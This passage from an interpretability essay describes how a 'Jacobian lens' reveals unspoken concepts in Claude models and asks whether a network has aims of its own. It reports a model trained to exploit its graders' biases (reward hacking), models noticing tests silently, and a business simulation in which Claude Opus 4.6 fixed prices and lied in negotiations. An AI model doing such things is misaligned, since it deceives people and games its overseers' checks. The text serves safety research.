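The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$. $J_\ell$ is the average of this derivative over positions and 1,000 texts, so it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than the details of one prompt. After $J_\ell$ is applied to an activation and the result is rescaled, the matrix $W_U$ converts it into a score for every token. The logit lens, which researchers also used on Leela, does the same without $J_\ell$.

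The lens can reveal a concept that the model uses but does not output. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model outputs "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the output changed to "6". Similar swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for Haiku 4.5. In a couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it.

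The directions the lens finds account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on reasoning. The researchers made a separate representation of each unspoken concept and split it into the part the lens captures and the rest. Swapping the captured part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of cases, but this fell to 6% when the researchers held the captured part at its original value.

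More routine processing doesn't seem to depend on these directions. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In one experiment, the prompt states that the model's last choice made it happy or sad, and instructs it to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch. The lens shows words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the model answers, and swapping them reverses its choice. The model therefore represents a strategy and acts on it. But the prompt supplied both strategies and identified the good outcome, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a preference of its own.

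### The Assistant's point of view

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a post-trained model with its pretrained version. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. At the word "is", the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" in the pretrained one. When a user mentioned a recent death, both models' replies expressed sympathy, but the post-trained model represented words such as "sorry" and "grief" more strongly while still processing the message.

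This may be the Assistant's point of view, but it could also be a form of the pre-caching described earlier. A pretrained model has to predict the user's next word, but post-training mostly rewards the reply, so the model can use its processing of the user's words to prepare that reply. A safety warning is useful preparation for an answer about an overdose, whether or not the network has anything like a viewpoint.

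In another experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. The lens showed "BUT" much more strongly after this opening than it did in the pretrained model, or when the reply started with the preferred option or a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. It seems to have registered a conflict with its preference, but the preference did not determine its reply.

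The lens can also pick up signs that a model has registered a situation as a test without saying so.

A further experiment used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in the systems that graded its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without this training. An explicitly represented objective might leave this kind of trace. But the training had also taught the model a lot about reward systems and their biases, so the words may show only that this subject was always active, not that the model was searching for answers that would score well.

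### How strong the evidence from the lens is

Gurnee and colleagues compare the directions found by the lens to a global workspace. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, responded in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They agree that the parallels are close, but distinguish making information widely available from monitoring oneself. The pretrained model seems to have the first ability but not the second. They see preliminary signs of self-monitoring after post-training, such as the word "damn" appearing in the lens when the model has been told not to think about something and thinks about it anyway.

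Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. A transformer has no loops to sustain a thought within a single pass, and it has no body. Its weights don't change during a conversation, so it keeps no lasting memory of it. They doubt that it has any sense of a continuous self. This matters less for agency than for consciousness, since training could store a lasting preference in the weights. A workspace also isn't evidence of an agent in itself, because it could serve any aim or none. The pretrained model has a workspace but no particular point of view.

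At Anthropic's request, an outside researcher reviewed the work and reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The researcher found the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing, but described the lens as a rough approximation that will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. The researcher also noted that the lens mainly shows which concepts are present and reveals little about how the model computes them. This limitation is serious here because both definitions of an agent or optimizer depend on how a system reaches its choices.

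In a test on two versions of GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next word from earlier layers. This was true at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words further ahead. But recovering the next word is a poor test of whether a lens finds unspoken concepts, because a lens that correctly showed the concept "spider" would fail if the next word were "8". The larger GPT-2 also had only 355 million parameters, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have a similar workspace.

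### From representing an agent to being one

A network can represent an agent without being one. ToMnet represented agents that preferred certain objects, but it only produced forecasts, and nobody acted on them. Its success at predicting that an agent would search for a blue square is no evidence that ToMnet itself wanted the square.

A chatbot is a less clear case, because the user receives the words it predicts for the Assistant, and a computer sometimes runs them as commands. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. If a network works through a character's aims and the consequences of each option, and a computer carries out the character's choice, the system as a whole meets Marks and colleagues' definition of an agent, and its effects are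 real even if the process is called a simulation.

This argument needs evidence that the network works through those steps. Most mechanisms that researchers have traced are simpler, like the lookback that finds Carla's drink. Even a full simulation would only show that the Assistant has aims, not that the network does. Karvonen's chess network can play like a strong or a weak player, depending on which one the game so far suggests. If the network itself aimed to win, it would play as well as it could in both cases.

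### From planning a sentence to pursuing an outcome

Planning a rhyme isn't evidence of a wider aim either, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to write "rabbit" concerned only its own text. Leela's lookahead is closer to pursuing an outcome, because its moves have consequences in a game. But in most of the "forgotten" puzzles, its value output was higher for the correct move than for the one its policy favored, and an agent that chose moves for their expected results would have played the correct move.

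A language test could have a model write a letter to persuade Ana to accept a draw. Suppose researchers find a representation in the model of how she will react to each argument. If they change it so that it predicts flattery will annoy her, and the model drops the flattery, the model is choosing its words for their effect on her. That would show reasoning about consequences outside the text. The aim might still come from the prompt, and disappear as soon as someone asked the model to persuade her to play on.

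### Observations that would separate the views

A network's own aim should persist when the character changes. The coin toss could be extended to test this, for example by having the model write the words of a villain who hopes for tails. Researchers could also suppress the Assistant's representations while the model predicts the result. The views lead to different expectations:

| View | Coin toss in the villain's text | Effect of suppressing the Assistant's representations |
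|---|---|---|
| The network only predicts text | No bias, unless the story suggests one | None |
| The Assistant's traits leak into other text | Bias towards the Assistant's preference | The bias disappears |
| The network expects stories to suit the Assistant | Bias towards the Assistant's preference | Depends on where the network represents that expectation |
| The network has preferences of its own | Bias towards the network's preference | The bias remains |

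The results for Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against the first row as an account of post-trained models. They do not distinguish between the other three rows, partly because the network's supposed preferences match the Assistant's. If both sets of preferences depended on the same directions, suppressing one set would also remove the other. A better test would check whether the network favours an outcome that the Assistant has no reason to favour.

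The test should also require the model to reason about consequences. For instance, the coin might decide which of two doors opens, and the task might depend on what is behind that door. If researchers swapped only the model's representations of what was behind each door, a preference for the outcome should make the model favour the other side of the coin. A learned dislike of certain words would be less likely to produce this switch.

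The strongest evidence for an agent behind the character would be an outcome that the network keeps bringing about through different means and different characters, including characters who would oppose it. Researchers would also need to find a representation of that outcome and show that changing it redirects the network's outputs. A router could produce part of this pattern by switching characters at moments that favour the outcome, so researchers would have to check whether the outcome still occurs when they prevent the switch.

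Failing to find such a representation would be weaker evidence that no agent exists because, as Marks and colleagues suggest, current methods may be best at finding what a network inherited from pretraining. Researchers could measure this limitation by training a network to pursue an aim that none of its characters share, then checking whether their methods detect that aim.
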